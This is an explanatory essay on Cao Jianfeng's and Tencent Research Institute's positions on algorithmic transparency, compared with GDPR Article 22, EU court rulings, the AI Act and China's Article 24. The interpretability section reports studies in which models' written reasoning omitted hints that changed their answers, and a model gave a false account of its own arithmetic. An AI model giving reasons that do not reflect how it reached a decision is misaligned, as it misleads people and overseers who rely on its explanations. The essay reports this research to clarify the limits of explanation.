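# Cao Jianfeng on algorithmic transparency, explainability and the right to explanation

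## Who Cao Jianfeng is and what he has written on transparency

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), who signs English texts as Jeff Cao, is a Chinese legal scholar working on the law and ethics of artificial intelligence. One of his subjects is algorithmic transparency, which means making available the information that an algorithmic system is in use, what it is for, how it works and how it performs. Transparency matters most when software makes decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. If a bank's software turns down a loan, for example, lawyers disagree about what explanation the bank owes the applicant. Cao's former employer, the internet company Tencent, published an answer through its research institute. It said that the applicant should get reasons rather than the full workings of the algorithm, and that users and regulators should receive different information. Several of the texts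 behind this answer are credited to other people or to no one, though readers easily take it for Cao's own.

### Career and employer

Cao holds a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. From 2015 to 2026 he was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute, the policy institute of the company that makes the messaging app WeChat. He is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Jianfeng Cao*. He also sits on the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, is vice-chair of the corresponding committee in Shenzhen, and is an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance. The World Economic Forum's profile *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, from his Tencent years, also lists visiting posts at two Shanghai law schools and mentions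 his contact with policy makers. By July 2026 he appears under his new affiliation, apparently as an expert adviser, in a Fudan University report on the ethics of superintelligence by Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) and colleagues (2026), *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*.

Cao worked on AI governance, including disclosure duties, for eleven years while employed by Tencent, which is subject to such duties. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to keep those decisions transparent, and it lets people demand an explanation of decisions that seriously affect their rights and interests. Tencent has a good deal at stake in how regulators read that article. WeChat had over a billion users in 2018, and by 2019 the company was screening medical images for signs of cancer in hundreds of hospitals and testing self-driving cars. Having to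 publish code would burden such a company much more than having to give short explanations.

That is a reason to ask whether each of the institute's arguments for the lighter duty would persuade someone with no stake in Tencent, but it does not make those arguments wrong.

### The black box problem

Suppose a programmer at a bank writes a rule by hand to refuse any applicant who earns under 5,000 yuan a month or missed two payments in the past year. Anyone who can read the program can find the rule, and a refused applicant can learn which condition led to her refusal.

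A trained model has no such line. The programmer writes a procedure that takes in facts about the applicant as numbers, multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. Training sets the weights. The computer runs thousands of past cases through the procedure, compares each output with what really happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking.

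A very simple model of this kind is still readable. Let the score be

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where x₁ is income, x₂ is the number of missed payments, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b is a constant. The weight w₂ is then the number of points that each missed payment adds or takes away, for every applicant alike. Neural networks, the models behind most current AI, put further layers of sums in between:

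h = g(Wx + c), s = v · h + b

Here x is the full list of facts about the applicant, W is a table of weights, c is a list of constants, and h is a list of intermediate results (the "hidden layer"). The function g puts a simple bend in the line, for instance by turning every negative number into zero, and v is a second list of weights. Because of that bend, a missed payment no longer changes the score by a fixed amount. Its effect depends on which entries of h are above zero, and that depends on her income, her age and everything else in x. Large models stack many such layers and hold billions of weights, and an engineer can inspect every multiplication without finding anything that corresponds to a reason.

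People in the field use "black box" to mean a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose workings nobody can follow. Dean Pomerleau first ran into this problem in 1991, when he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University teaching a computer to steer a military Humvee, as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts. Robinson (2026), in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, still called our understanding of how AI reasons "startlingly limited", though he added that researchers were starting to fix this. The problem is plain in consumer lending. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, from the Wharton business school, points out that a person refused a credit card is unlikely to accept "I don't know why that happened" as an answer.

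Algorithms can be opaque because companies keep them secret or because people can't understand them. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic transparency?* notes that most social media companies treat their algorithms as secrets, and that even employees with access often can't understand them. A court or regulator can end the secrecy by ordering disclosure, but that won't make a model with a billion weights understandable.

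### Transparency, explainability and source code

Explainability is the ability to give reasons for a system's output that a person can understand. Many writers also call this "interpretability", but others keep that word for the study of a model's inner workings. Source code is the program text that humans write, unlike the weights, which a model learns from data. In the loan example, the source code is the short procedure that multiplies and adds. Two banks could run the same procedure with different weights and reach opposite decisions about the same applicant.

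A company can therefore provide one of these without the others. A bank might offer transparency without explainability by announcing that it uses a model and publishing the model's purpose and error rate, while still being unable to tell an applicant why it rejected her. Another bank might tell her that it rejected her because of two missed payments, but keep its code secret. A third could publish all its code without helping her understand the decision.

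Scholars do not agree on how much "transparency" covers. Under MIT Sloan's working definition, researchers should be able to study the algorithms that make decisions and recommendations. Article 24 gives a claim to the affected individual. An Jincheng (安晋城, 2023) writes in *算法透明层次论* ("On the Levels of Algorithmic Transparency") that Chinese legal scholars have never settled on a common understanding of transparency, and that some think it very important while others think it achieves almost nothing. An Jincheng also finds Article 24 too general to answer several key questions.

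His own remedy is to sort transparency into levels. On the technical side, he separates model-centred from user-centred transparency, and transparency built into a model from transparency that comes afterwards. The one-line loan score has the built-in kind, since its formula shows what counts and by how much. A network with many layers has to be explained afterwards, usually with a separate technique, and the explanation may not be faithful to what the network did.

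### The texts and who signed them

The earliest items are probably two articles in Chinese, *人工智能：机器歧视及应对之策* ("Artificial intelligence: machine discrimination and how to respond") and *怎样应对人工智能带来的伦理问题* ("How to deal with the ethical problems that AI brings"). Cao probably wrote both, as well as a later piece whose title begins *迈向可信AI* ("Towards trustworthy AI"), but his authorship of all three is unconfirmed. Even if he wrote them, their titles are poor evidence of his views on disclosure. In their profiles of him, the Berggruen Institute credits him with dozens of papers and commentaries and the World Economic Forum with hundreds of papers and articles, but neither names any.

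The record is firmer from 30 July 2018, when the online magazine ChinaFile published a written discussion, *China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?*, with a signed comment by Cao. He wrote that algorithms "can be very difficult to understand", that a society driven by them may therefore face risks, and that these risks call for legal and ethical rules, which European countries had already begun to make. He was presenting the black box problem as a reason for regulation, but he did not say what anyone should disclose or to whom.

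In the same comment he counted China's "relatively loose Internet regulation" among its advantages over Silicon Valley, because it tolerates innovation. The two positions are compatible but in tension, and both are useful context for his later work. Another contributor to ChinaFile's discussion, Lotus Ruan, had criticised Tencent by name over WeChat's merging of private and public life and its digital identity scheme with local government in Guangdong. Cao did not address this criticism in his comment.

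Next come the ARCC principles, under which AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Pony Ma, Tencent's founder and chief executive, proposed them in late 2018. Jason Si, then dean of Tencent Research Institute, put them into English and elaborated them, choosing an acronym that sounds like "ark" so as to recall Noah's, according to an undated page of the Tencent Research Institute. Si presented them to an international audience in May 2019 in an article for the World Economic Forum, *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019). The news site TechNode republished it under his name, and in that version Si (2019) explains that the hidden layers of a deep network are impenetrable even to its developers, so that after a car accident it could take years to find the fault. (Both versions give the third principle once as "comprehensive", evidently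 a slip.)

"Comprehensible" is the principle that bears on transparency, and on its undated page the institute broke it into five parts:

- work on the black box problem, through algorithmic transparency and audits
- "differential transparency", the idea that different parties need different information
- explanation in preference to technical transparency
- public engagement, together with individual rights, among them the right to challenge a decision that an AI system made or assisted
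- the user's right to know a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact

The institute restated the list, with some changes of wording, in the slide deck *Tencent AI and ethics* (April 2020). The undated page lists intellectual property, technical features and the audience's technical literacy as considerations affecting how much to disclose; the slides add data privacy and the safety of AI applications. The slides are also more definite that an explanation need not include the complete algorithm or every step it took.

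Those two ideas, differential transparency and explanation over technical disclosure, are the core of the position a reader might associate with Cao. But the institute credits Ma and Si with ARCC, and the slides with the 2020 wording carry only the institute's name. Cao may well have helped with the drafting, since he was on the staff throughout and ChinaFile's 2018 profile lists AI governance and ethics first among his research topics, but this is a guess from his job description.

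The explainable AI report of January 2022, including its recommendations on graded transparency, should also be attributed to Tencent Research Institute until a title page or preface shows who wrote it. The institute's release notice, *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022), dated 21 January, names no author. It presents the report as the first in China on the subject, with a detailed account of the thinking and practice behind opening the algorithmic black box. According to the Berggruen Institute, Cao led the planning and writing of more than a dozen industry reports on the internet and AI, and this could easily be one of them.

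Two essays from 2025 extend the subject to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The first, from June, covers interpretability in the narrower sense of attempts to understand what happens inside a large model. Cao's authorship of it is unconfirmed, and his work in the field at the time is not enough to attribute its views to him.

The second essay, from November 2025, covers AI transparency more broadly, and its page does name Cao. According to the editor's note, it draws on a talk by Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, but the views are the compiler's own. The byline suggests that Cao is the compiler. If so, he is responsible for the essay's judgements, though some of its concepts and examples may have come from Chan. A reader can therefore safely say that Cao put forward the essay's proposals in November 2025, but would need to compare the essay with Chan's talk before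 saying that he originated them.

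## The right to explanation and Article 22 of the GDPR

A right to explanation legally entitles people to learn why an automated system made a decision about them. Mostowy (2022), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, describes a man who had driven for Uber for two years, with high ratings from riders, when the company's software flagged his account and he lost his job. Uber told him only that he was accused of "fraudulent activities". He pleaded for more information or a meeting but got neither. He also had to defend his driver's licence before the city government. He then sued under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law.

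The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether it entitles someone subject to an automated decision to an explanation. The EU's highest court decided in February 2025 that it does, relying mainly on Article 15, which gives people access to information about how others use their data. No known text signed by Cao interprets Article 22, but the position that Tencent Research Institute published while he worked there can be tested against the law.

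### What the GDPR provides

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, in the law's preamble, gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. A company can't avoid the article by having an employee click "approve". Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in April 2023, when it found that human involvement in several dismissals of Uber drivers was little more than symbolic.

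Article 22(2) has three exceptions. A company may decide by software alone if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

"Necessary" is a strict test, so a company can't rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work equally well. An employer with an exceptionally large number of applications for one post might be able to rely on it, because people could not realistically read them all.

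When a company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least three safeguards: the person can have a human intervene, express her point of view, and contest the decision. Article 22(4) adds stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as data about health. None of these paragraphs mentions an explanation.

Articles 13 to 15 cover the information a company must give people about their data. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what it holds. For automated decisions under Article 22, all three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. The wording goes back to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which gave people a right to know the logic of automatic processing,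 though hardly anyone went to court over it.

Only Recital 71 of the GDPR includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that the person has to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it is a prohibition, a bank must fit within an exception before it lets software decide applications. If it is a right to object, the bank can let the software decide every application until somebody complains, which most people will never do.

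### The scholarly debate

The case for a "right to explanation" began in 2016, when Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create one. They relied on the duty to give meaningful information about the logic involved. They reasoned that information about a trained model means little unless it shows how the inputs relate to the predictions, such as which features count most and whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely.

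Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), replied that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished an explanation of how a system works from an explanation of one particular decision. A company has to give the notices under Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, usually before it has made any decision, so those notices can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. The legislative history supports their reading too. The European Parliament had wanted the explanation of a decision in the binding text, but negotiators left it in the recital, probably deliberately.

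Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered later in 2017 that "meaningful" has to mean meaningful to the person who receives the information. At a minimum, she should learn enough to use her other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one can separate the system from the decision so neatly. Take an invented loan score with two inputs:

s = 0.02 × monthly income − 40 × missed payments

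Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns 6,000 yuan and has missed two payments scores 120 − 80 = 40, and the bank turns her down. The formula describes the whole system, but she can also use it to explain her refusal by putting in her own figures. Most trained models, once fixed, likewise give the same output for the same inputs. But if the model were a network with many layers, she would need someone to translate the formula for her.

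Wachter and colleagues had the stronger argument from the drafting history, and Selbst and Powles had the stronger one from the law's purpose. A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it was based on. The Uber driver could deny fraud in general terms, but he could not show that a particular trip was innocent without knowing which trip the software had flagged.

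Edwards and Veale, also writing in 2017, argued that even a real right to explanation was unlikely to be a complete remedy for algorithmic harms. Individuals would have to notice a problem, ask about it and make sense of the answer, and discrimination may appear only when someone compares thousands of cases. Vogl, Farhangi and Casey (2018), in *Rethinking Explainable Machines*, looked instead at enforcement. The GDPR had given data protection authorities broad powers to investigate companies and fine them heavily, so companies would in practice have to follow the regulators' reading of the law, whichever side was right about the right to explanation.

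Those regulators and the national courts soon had many cases to decide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* draws on more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and official guidance documents.

### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its first major ruling on Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

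The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the bank could have said that it didn't know how the score was produced and SCHUFA could have said that it had decided nothing, leaving the applicant unable to learn the logic from either. The ruling widens Article 22 considerably, because having a bank clerk sign the refusal no longer takes the score outside the article if the clerk nearly always follows it. How much reliance counts as "strongly" can still be disputed in each case.

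The ruling also settled the dispute over whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right that a person must invoke. Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the Court confirmed it is a prohibition in principle, with the exceptions and safeguards set out in Article 22(2) and (3).

The second ruling, in case C-203/22, dates from 27 February 2025 and deals directly with explanation. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet for meaningful information about the logic involved, and the company cited trade secrecy. An Austrian court found that the company had breached Article 15, but the customer couldn't get that decision enforced, and a Vienna court asked the Court of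 Justice what information the company had to give her.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives a person a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated decision worked and of its result. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, and the company must provide the explanation even if the model is complex. The judges reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that a person needs to understand the decision to express her view and contest it under Article 22(3).

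The Court thought it might suffice to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. In the invented loan example, the bank could write that the applicant would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, or with an income of 6,500 yuan. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such "counterfactual" explanations with Chris Russell in 2017, because a company can give them without disclosing the model. They suit a refused applicant quite well, since they tell her what to dispute or change. But a model with hundreds of inputs will usually have many possible counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which ones to mention.

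On trade secrets, the Court rejected both automatic disclosure and automatic refusal. A company that believes the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule excluding access to business secrets. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, had already envisaged such a procedure. In Out-Law's *Disclosure of algorithms envisaged under EU GDPR*, the lawyer Malcolm Dowden expected that part of the opinion to be "controversial". Companies lose the power to judge their own claims to secrecy, but they do not have to publish anything.

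The ruling does not specify how detailed an explanation has to be. In *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐* ("The legal meaning and practice of AI explainability"), the Taiwanese law professor Huang (黃詩淳) offers a workable list: an overview of the training data, the type of model, the most important factors, the model's performance, and information about people who received similar decisions. Huang leaves out source code and the weight of each factor. Most of the list would fit the Court's approach, but an applicant who learns only the type of model and its general performance would still not know what happened in her own case.

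A company also needs a way to find the true reasons. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, connects the right to explanation with the GDPR's principle of data protection by design, which requires companies to build safeguards into a system from the start. The connection makes practical sense because explanations worked out afterwards can be unreliable.

### The AI Act and the digital omnibus

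Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds an express right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the AI systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those for credit scoring and recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

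Article 86 does not require that software alone made the decision. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, notes that automated decision-making systems may replace human decision-makers or support them, depending on the design. Article 86 covers both kinds, whereas the GDPR covers supporting systems only where the human follows their output as closely as in SCHUFA. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

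In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes its aim as cutting companies' compliance costs. The proposal would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which companies may make them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision, which would greatly weaken the requirement that the automated decision be "necessary" for the contract.

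A less conspicuous change in the proposal could matter more for explanations. A company could refuse an access request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Since the Court placed the right to explanation in Article 15, a company might use this change against a dismissed worker who wants evidence for a lawsuit. Uber drivers have used access requests in this way. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that finds the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

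None of this had changed Article 22 by early December 2026. The national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the other EU institutions come next, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed postponing the chapter on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk category, so people may have to wait beyond the original date to use it.

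### Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law

China's law, which came into force in November 2021, was clearer than the GDPR in one respect, because Article 24 puts the right to an explanation of decisions with major effects in the binding text. The article also lets a person refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Because the word "alone" appears only in the part about refusal, the right to an explanation could extend to a loan decision that a bank employee had reviewed.

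In other respects Article 24 is weaker or less complete. A company can automate a decision without needing an exception, and it is up to the individual to refuse. The article doesn't define a major effect, list what an explanation must contain, or provide a procedure for trade secrets. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms repeat the duty to explain major effects but don't fill these gaps. Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, describes a regime that China has built gradually across many areas of law.

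An Jincheng finds that the Chinese rules are inconsistent about how binding transparency is meant to be, and proposes a mixture of soft, intermediate and strict norms. He also argues that transparency is useful for improving algorithms and proving what they did, and is valuable in itself because it supports personal freedom and dignity. If he is right, a company cannot answer a request for reasons just by showing that its model is accurate.

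Few reported judgments seem to apply the right to an explanation. In Xinmin Weekly (2023), the lawyer Liu Xinyu (刘新宇) plausibly attributes the general shortage of judgments on platform algorithms to settlements. A platform that expects to lose would rather settle than have a judgment against it. If it has overcharged a customer for a flight, it might offer five or even ten free tickets, and most people accept. These settlements may benefit the customers, but they prevent the courts from ruling on what the law requires.

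Liu also describes a law student who approached his firm in 2022. She posted videos of herself dancing, which usually drew a few hundred views, until one drew dozens of times as many, along with obscene comments. She suspected that the platform had labelled the video as sexually suggestive and pushed it to users who wanted such material. Liu and his colleagues concluded that the platform's logic and labels would be very hard to obtain. An explanation might have confirmed or refuted her suspicion, but to claim one under Article 24 she would first have had to show that an automated decision had seriously affected her, and the evidence for that was on the platform's servers.

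### Cao's position and that of his institute

Cao's signed comment for ChinaFile in July 2018, two months after the GDPR began to apply, doesn't deal with disclosure. He has no known signed text on whether Article 22 creates a binding right to explanation, what an explanation must contain, or what China should take from the European model. We also can't infer what he thought of Article 24 from his job at Tencent while it was being drafted.

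In slides from April 2020, Tencent Research Institute recommended explaining the actions and decisions of AI systems "where appropriate", without giving the complete algorithm or the full set of steps. Nearly five years later, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice reached almost the same conclusion about the form an explanation should take. The Court had no stake in Tencent's business, so its agreement is good evidence that this part of the institute's view had merit beyond suiting the company. The institute also wanted explanations for decisions that AI merely assisted, which goes beyond the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and is closer to Article 86 of the AI Act.

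The words "where appropriate" now look less satisfactory. They don't specify who decides what is appropriate, and a company would naturally assume that it does. Under the GDPR, a person can demand an explanation whenever the decision falls within Article 22. Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, she can demand one whenever the decision has a major effect on her. The institute also listed intellectual property among the considerations that limit disclosure. EU law recognizes it too, but since 2025 a regulator or a court has had to decide how much weight it gets.

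## Disclosing source code or giving reasons

Cao is not known to have said, in any text he signed, whether publishing source code would be a workable way to make automated decisions transparent, though his 2018 remark that algorithms are hard to understand might be a reason to doubt it. The closest answer is the ARCC clause that Tencent Research Institute titles "Explanation rather than technological transparency".

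The clause doesn't mention source code or give an argument. But the limits on disclosure that the institute lists just before it seem to match three common objections to publishing code: that it exposes trade secrets, that a trained model's code reveals little, and that most people can't read code. Critics of transparency often add that disclosure helps people game the system.

### A worked example

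The following scoring rule is an illustration and does not come from Cao or Tencent. A bank scores loan applicants by the formula

score = 2 × monthly income in thousand yuan − 5 × missed payments + years in job

and lends to anyone with at least 20 points. An applicant earns 9,000 yuan a month, has missed one payment and has been in her job for three years. She scores 18 − 5 + 3 = 16, and the bank refuses her.

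If the bank gives her the full formula, she can check the arithmetic and work out every way of passing. The bank could instead give her only the main reason, that the missed payment lowered her score by 5 points. This is easier to understand, and she can dispute it if she never missed a payment. Or the bank could tell her that she would have passed either with no missed payment, which would have given her a score of 21, or with an income of 11,000 yuan, which would have given her 20.

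The bank has some choice in what it includes in its short answers. The missed payment is the main reason only if the bank compares her with an applicant who has missed none. If it compared her with a typical borrower who earns 12,000 yuan, she would have lost 6 points for her income, and it would be equally true to call that the main reason. Seven years in the job would also have got her the loan, but the bank left out this third change.

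The short answers can also reveal the formula. Suppose the bank tells her that she scored 16, that the missed payment took off 5 points, and that an income of 11,000 yuan would have brought her exactly to 20. The extra 2,000 yuan would have added 4 points, so each thousand adds 2. Her income of 9,000 yuan therefore gave her 18 points, and the missed payment reduced that to 13, which leaves 3 points for her three years in the job. If the formula has no other terms, she can now work out all of it.

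She might learn less from the source code than from any of these answers, because the numbers 2, −5 and 1 could be stored in a separate file.

### The objections to publishing code

The objection that code reveals little without weights and data is therefore strong for trained models. Simply reading the weights doesn't reveal much either. Tencent and other companies have publicly released the weights of large language models, and researchers have learned a lot by experimenting with them, but not by simply reading them. The objection fails for rules that a programmer wrote by hand, because the code contains the whole decision procedure.

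Shen Weiwei (沈伟伟, 2019), a law professor in Beijing, takes this argument further in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"). Shen argues that a machine learning system keeps changing, so any version a company discloses is immediately out of date. Shen's examples are advertising that adjusts to each click and a blacklist of spam addresses that grows by the minute. These are fair examples, but a bank can keep its credit model fixed between updates and store a copy of each version. Shen makes an exception for a few tightly controlled systems that learn from past cases with known outcomes, which is how credit scoring usually works.

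Most people can't read code, which is a good reason not to give an applicant code instead of reasons. Xu Feng (徐凤, 2019) makes this point in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of the AI algorithm black box"), which deals mainly with automated investment advisers. But this is a weaker reason for keeping code from everyone. People who can't read code can still benefit when experts examine it, just as shareholders who don't read a company's accounts closely benefit from analysts who do.

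Shen replies that experts cost money and miss things. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption program, went unnoticed for two years although the code was public. But Neel Mehta, the Google engineer who first reported it, found it by going through that code, so publishing the code did work as a safeguard in this case, though slowly. Shen's stronger argument is that a company can bury the important parts of a disclosure under masses of irrelevant material.

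The trade secrets objection is the one that suits Tencent best, and it has some force because a competitor could copy a published model. But judges and auditors can examine a model in confidence. Xu accepts that a company cannot use trade secrets to block a judge's review when someone claims that an algorithm has violated their rights, and the Court of Justice took a similar position in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. The objection still seems to carry considerable weight in Chinese courts. Wan and Peng (2024), in *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization*, find that legal duties of transparency are hard to enforce there because companies plead trade secrets and privacy and no clear standard exists.

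Shen's best evidence that people game published algorithms is Google's search engine. Google at first published the criteria its PageRank algorithm used to rank websites. Phishing sites and companies that mass-produced worthless articles used those criteria to climb the rankings, so Google kept later changes secret. Xu adds that credit agencies around the world withhold their scoring systems to stop people from faking a good record.

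How much this matters depends on what people have to do to score better. If the applicant in the example starts paying her bills on time, the bank has got what it wanted. If she could gain points by filling in the form in a certain style, the bank would lose money by letting her know, whether it disclosed the code or gave the style of her form as the reason for the refusal. The gaming objection therefore counts against informative reasons as well as against code, so it does little to support the ARCC clause's choice between them.

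### Why a neural network has no readable formula

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a small neural network that has the same three inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units. Because each unit adds to the score only for some applicants, the 100 units can divide the possible applicants into as many as

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

groups. Within each group the score is a plain weighted sum like the bank's old formula, but every group can have its own weights. An engineer could print out the formula for the applicant's own group, but it might no longer hold if she earned 500 yuan more.

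Engineers therefore approximate the network. A common technique, LIME, changes the applicant's details slightly many times, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The bank can then give her a main reason, but that reason describes the formula and may not match what the network did. The explanation can also fail after the model is updated. *数字金融场景中人工智能模型可解释性风险的特征与治理研究* (Zhang Runchi 张润驰 and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in digital finance, lists this among the main sources of risk.

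### Looking inside language models

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for studying the inner workings of large language models. Tencent Research Institute's essay, which Cao may not have written, followed in June. Amodei wanted to detect deception in models and prevent misuse. He also hoped that people could learn from the patterns models find in scientific data, and could judge whether a model might be sentient. His reason closest to the right to explanation was that companies can't use opaque models where the law requires them to give reasons, as it does for some mortgage decisions.

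The institute's essay describes four technical routes, beginning with automated descriptions of neurons, the individual units of a network. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older GPT-2 and write a short description of what they had in common. GPT-4 then predicted from the description alone where the neuron would be active. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

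One difficulty is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Feature extraction deals with this by training a second network to represent the first network's activity as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at once. In 2024, Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Such interventions are good evidence that a feature affects the output.

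Reading a model's written reasoning takes much less work, since many current models write out their steps before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether these steps accurately reflect how a model reaches its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the answer in the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and current ones may do better. But if a bank used a model with this fault, a stray remark in an applicant's file could decide her case and never appear in the reasons she received.

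Circuit tracing follows the chain of features that leads to an answer. Anthropic's researchers used it in March 2025 to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave a clear but incorrect explanation, describing the method children learn at school of adding the digits and carrying the one.

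Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, offers a theoretical reason for such errors. When a model explains its answer, it just runs again and produces more text. If it has no information about how it reached the answer, its explanation can't reflect that process. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said it was.

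His argument depends on the condition introduced by "if", which later work has weakened a little. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported an experiment in which he planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 named the concept about 20% of the time. Models apparently have some access to their own workings, but far too little for a bank to rely on.

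Circuit tracing is better evidence than a model's own account, but it was a research tool that a bank could not use for each refusal. It gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours to analyze. A court would also have trouble judging the result. The Chinese survey *大语言模型可解释性研究综述* ("A survey on the explainability of large language models") finds that the field still lacks a precise definition of explainability and an accepted standard for evaluating it.

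The simplest solution for a loan decision is to use a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions about people should rest on such models, and that they are often as accurate as black boxes. An Jincheng's levels of transparency include "simulatable" models, which a person can work through by hand. The three-term loan formula is one such model, and an explanation based on it is certain to be faithful, which no technique can yet guarantee for a large network.

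### Two Chinese critics

Shen Weiwei thinks that legal scholars have greatly overrated transparency and that it is usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen also argues that national security often rules it out, as with missile guidance software or the program that selects airport passengers for extra checks. Even full disclosure in advance would not prevent failures that depend on outside conditions such as the weather. Shen concedes that the public could safely see the code of voting machines, because a voter can't change the result by knowing how the machine counts.

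Shen would instead hold companies responsible after the fact for what their algorithms do, following the model of American litigation over file-sharing software. Courts at first examined whether a service ran a central server, but by the Grokster case of 2005 they were asking whether the company had helped its users infringe copyright. They could answer that without examining the technology in much detail. Shen expects this approach to be generally cheaper, because harm is easier to establish once it has happened.

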